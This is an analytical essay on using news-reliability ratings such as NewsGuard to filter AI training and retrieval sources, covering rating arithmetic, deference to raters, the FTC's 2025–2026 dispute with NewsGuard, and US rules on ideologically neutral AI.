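NewsGuard gives 7.5 of its 100 points for disclosing ownership, so an otherwise perfect outlet that doesn't name its owner scores 92.5, and a filter set at 60 keeps it. Hidden ownership changes the result only for a site that would otherwise score at least 60 but less than 67.5. The filter discards that site's articles but keeps equally accurate ones from an otherwise identical site that names its owner.

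The best defence of rating outlets on whether they disclose their owners is that analysts read only a sample of each outlet's articles, and a hidden owner may make errors in the rest more likely. Researchers could test this by comparing sites with the same record on false content and checking whether those with hidden owners later publish more errors. If they don't, a developer who wants only accuracy should drop the criterion. Honest outlets sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, as when exiled journalists hide their names to protect relatives at home.

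### A low-rated outlet with a true story

In October 2007 the *National Enquirer*, an American supermarket tabloid, reported that the presidential candidate John Edwards was having an affair. Edwards denied it, and most large news organisations did not cover the story until he admitted the affair in August 2008. During those ten months, an assistant that excluded tabloids would have found little except the denial.

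Suppose 30 of every 100 such exclusives prove true. An assistant would make 70 false statements if it repeated them all as fact, and would withhold 30 true stories if it blocked them all. It could instead give an accurate answer in all 100 cases by telling users that one tabloid has made the claim, that the person denies it and that no other outlet has confirmed it.

It would also spread 70 false rumours, and some readers would remember the accusation and forget the caveat. A developer might reasonably block unconfirmed claims about private individuals but report those about presidential candidates. That choice depends on harm and privacy, neither of which a reliability score measures.

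The problem mostly affects retrieval. A model pretrained in 2009 would have learned about the affair from highly rated outlets, although a filter could still remove true stories that only low-rated outlets ever reported.

### A state outlet that is accurate except about its government

A state outlet might publish 1,000 articles, 100 of them about its own government. If 60 per cent of those 100 are flawed, along with 5 per cent of the other 900, the outlet has published 105 flawed articles.

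| Rule | Articles kept | Share flawed | Sound articles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole outlet | 1,000 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Remove the whole outlet | 0 | – | 895 |
| Remove only its coverage of its own government | 900 | 5% | 40 |

With a single score, the developer must choose between the first two rows, and the topic rule is clearly better than either. The topic rule still requires judgment, since someone must decide whether an article about a border dispute is "about" the government. The rule also cannot restore what the outlet leaves out. If the outlet ignores a protest, its remaining articles may be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the country.

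The same rule makes sense for a private newspaper that covers its owner's other businesses. A developer who does not know who owns an outlet cannot tell on which subjects to distrust it, which is a better reason to care about ownership than the one behind a points deduction. Hidden ownership is therefore a reason to seek a second source on sensitive subjects, rather than to remove every article.

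### When deferring to a rater makes sense

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) considers who should set standards of truth for AI systems. It proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. The paper warns that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

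Their standard applies to what a model states, whereas a source filter controls what it reads. An assistant that recommended a cancer cure from Natural News would be negligent, but one that repeated an undetected error from a good newspaper probably would not be. A developer could meet the standard without site ratings, provided the model weighed its evidence well. A mistaken judgment about one statement is also easier to find and reverse than a mistaken rating that covers thousands of articles.

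In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who cannot judge a subject should choose an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He cautioned that agreement adds little when one expert copies another. This caution partly applies to reliability raters, since several of them draw on MBFC or the same fact-checkers.

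Track records are more promising. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Researchers could test raters similarly by saving today's scores and having independent checkers judge a random sample of each site's articles over the next year. A rater whose scores predicted the results well would deserve some deference, even from people who dislike its criteria.

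Philosophers disagree about how much people should defer to experts. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. Its instruction then replaces their own weighing of those reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Jennifer Lackey objected in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), arguing that people should treat experts as advisers because those who set aside their own evidence cannot notice when an expert says something outrageous.

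A filter makes the rater an authority in Raz's sense, because the model never sees the evidence that might contradict the score, whereas a source label makes the rater an adviser. In the CONFACT experiment, describing the sources helped all three models a little and removing low-rated ones made almost no difference, which slightly supports using the rater as an adviser. Treating the rater as an authority seems reasonable for known hoax sites, because checking each page would rarely change the rating.

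### Objections to one rater and objections to all

Critics of NewsGuard often combine complaints that need different remedies. One is that developers rely on a single organisation, which they can address by adding other raters. Another is that every rating contains value judgments. Switching to another rater, such as Ad Fontes, would not address this. Developers would have to check individual claims instead, which also takes judgment.

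A private company can raise the price of its ratings, change its methods or, as NewsGuard does, forbid researchers to publish its scores. Secrecy is a separate problem, since a private company can still publish its criteria, and NewsGuard does. Wikipedia's list is neither private nor secret. Someone who rejects its editors' judgment could still object to having it in a model, but could at least read the reasons for it.

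### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

American regulators have challenged the use of ratings in advertising, and the dispute could affect AI developers. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over its ratings, methods, communications and journalistic materials going back to 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media.

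In March 2026 the FTC refused to withdraw its demand to NewsGuard. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their ad agencies had agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists of unsuitable sites. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands, which Ferguson took as proof that the FTC had not singled it out. He also wrote that the demand had apparently not affected what NewsGuard published. But according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*, the company's lawyer had told a federal judge that NewsGuard no longer reported on misinformation in domestic advertisements.

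The FTC's conditions on an advertising merger may matter more to NewsGuard than the demand. In September 2025 the agency approved a final order on Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its rival Interpublic (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the merged company from steering American advertising by political viewpoint, including "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting," or by a third party's journalistic standards. The company can use a list based on such standards if a particular client expressly asks for one, but cannot offer that list to other clients. The order doesn't name NewsGuard, but it describes the kind of product NewsGuard sells. The FTC had tightened the wording after comments from Newsmax and others.

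NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that both the demand and the merger condition punished it for protected speech. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) cited a Supreme Court opinion that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The FTC then reached a similar settlement with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC and eight states alleged that the groups had colluded since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor" that penalised supposed misinformation. According to the law firm Proskauer, these orders also exempt fraudulent content. An agency can therefore still keep a client's ads off a scam site.

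On 16 April the FTC dropped its demand for documents, telling the court that the settlement had made them unnecessary. Soon afterwards, Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. At a hearing in October 2026, appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

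A parallel case has gone better for the FTC's opponents. A district court found that the agency had probably retaliated against Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and issued an injunction blocking the agency's demand. The same appeals court voted two to one against suspending the injunction, according to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment.

None of this prohibits an AI developer from using ratings. The orders bind a few advertising companies, and even those companies may use ratings at a client's request. Friedrich's decision was about harm, so it did not settle whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair or whether the FTC retaliated.

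The FTC's theory gives developers a reason to choose their sources separately. A developer that picks a rater on its own has made no agreement with a competitor. If the large AI companies adopted one blocklist through a trade association, that would look more like what the FTC alleged in advertising. A shared blocklist would also spread one rater's mistakes to all of those companies' assistants.

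Government pressure could also distort the ratings. A rating company that faces legal costs and lost clients has an incentive to raise the scores of outlets that officials favour. There is no evidence that NewsGuard has done so, but a developer who relied on a single rater might not notice if that rater did.

### US rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. The order makes an exception for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. It also states that the government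 should hesitate to regulate models sold privately, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The White House budget office, OMB, issued guidance that December. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a model's data card and acceptable-use policy, and may also ask about pretraining and later training, according to ExecutiveGov. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts free open-source models from the contract rules but advises agencies to check them too. By May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) told staff to include both principles in every new order for a language model.

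The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires sellers to supply information. A Lawfare commentary criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for sparing existing contracts.

Neither principle settles whether a seller may filter by source ratings. A supporter could defend the filter as truth-seeking, and a critic could call it a partisan judgment. The answer depends partly on whether the ratings are politically biased, which no one has measured well. Disclosing the filter would strengthen a seller's position, because there is an exception for judgments that users can see. A seller could also switch off a retrieval filter for federal customers, but would have to train a second model to undo a pretraining filter.

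The worry in *Truthful AI* about political capture applies here too. An official who decides which models count as neutral makes a contestable judgment and has more power to enforce it than any rating company.

### Safeguards

Outsiders can check whether a rater treats similar sites alike only if the rater publishes its criteria, its scores and the evidence for those scores. A reader cannot check NewsGuard's verdict on false content, for example, without seeing the articles that the analyst counted.

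Appeals work best when someone other than the rater decides them. A publisher also has to know there is something to appeal. It can see its NewsGuard score, but it can't see when an assistant leaves out one of its articles. Developers who filter retrieval could publish their lists of blocked sites and accept complaints directly. A successful appeal could then take effect the same day.

Using several raters can reduce mistakes, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose that each of three raters wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound sites and correctly fails 80 per cent of bad ones, and that their errors are independent:

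| Remove a site if it fails under | Sound sites removed | Bad sites removed |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen rater | 10% | 80% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51.2% |

Requiring two failures wrongly excludes fewer sound sites than relying on one rater, and it also lets through fewer bad ones. Requiring three protects almost all sound sites but lets through about half of the bad ones. If the raters all made the same errors, every row would match the first, so a developer should prefer raters with different methods and staff. The rule also works only for sites that several organisations have scored, and there are far fewer of those.

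Limiting ratings to some topics would avoid many disputes. A developer could apply them to medical questions, where there is better evidence that ratings predict misinformation, and not to political opinion. Choosing the topics is itself a judgment, and some questions, such as those about vaccine mandates, are both medical and political.

Developers can address the complaint that filtering is invisible by telling users about it. Hardly anyone would read a general notice in a policy document, so an assistant could instead state under an answer that it had excluded, for example, three pages, link to those pages and name the rater. For pretraining, the developer could publish the excluded domains and the date of the ratings, but could not tell a user how any particular answer would have differed without the filter.

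In retrieval, developers can best address the objection by letting users choose a rater or turn the filter off. Some users would pick a rater that favoured their own side. Most would probably keep the default, so the developer's choice would still matter. But the assistant can hold its answers to the same standard whatever the user chooses. If a user turns the filter off and asks about a miracle cure, the assistant can show the pages that recommend it and still explain that the evidence is against them.
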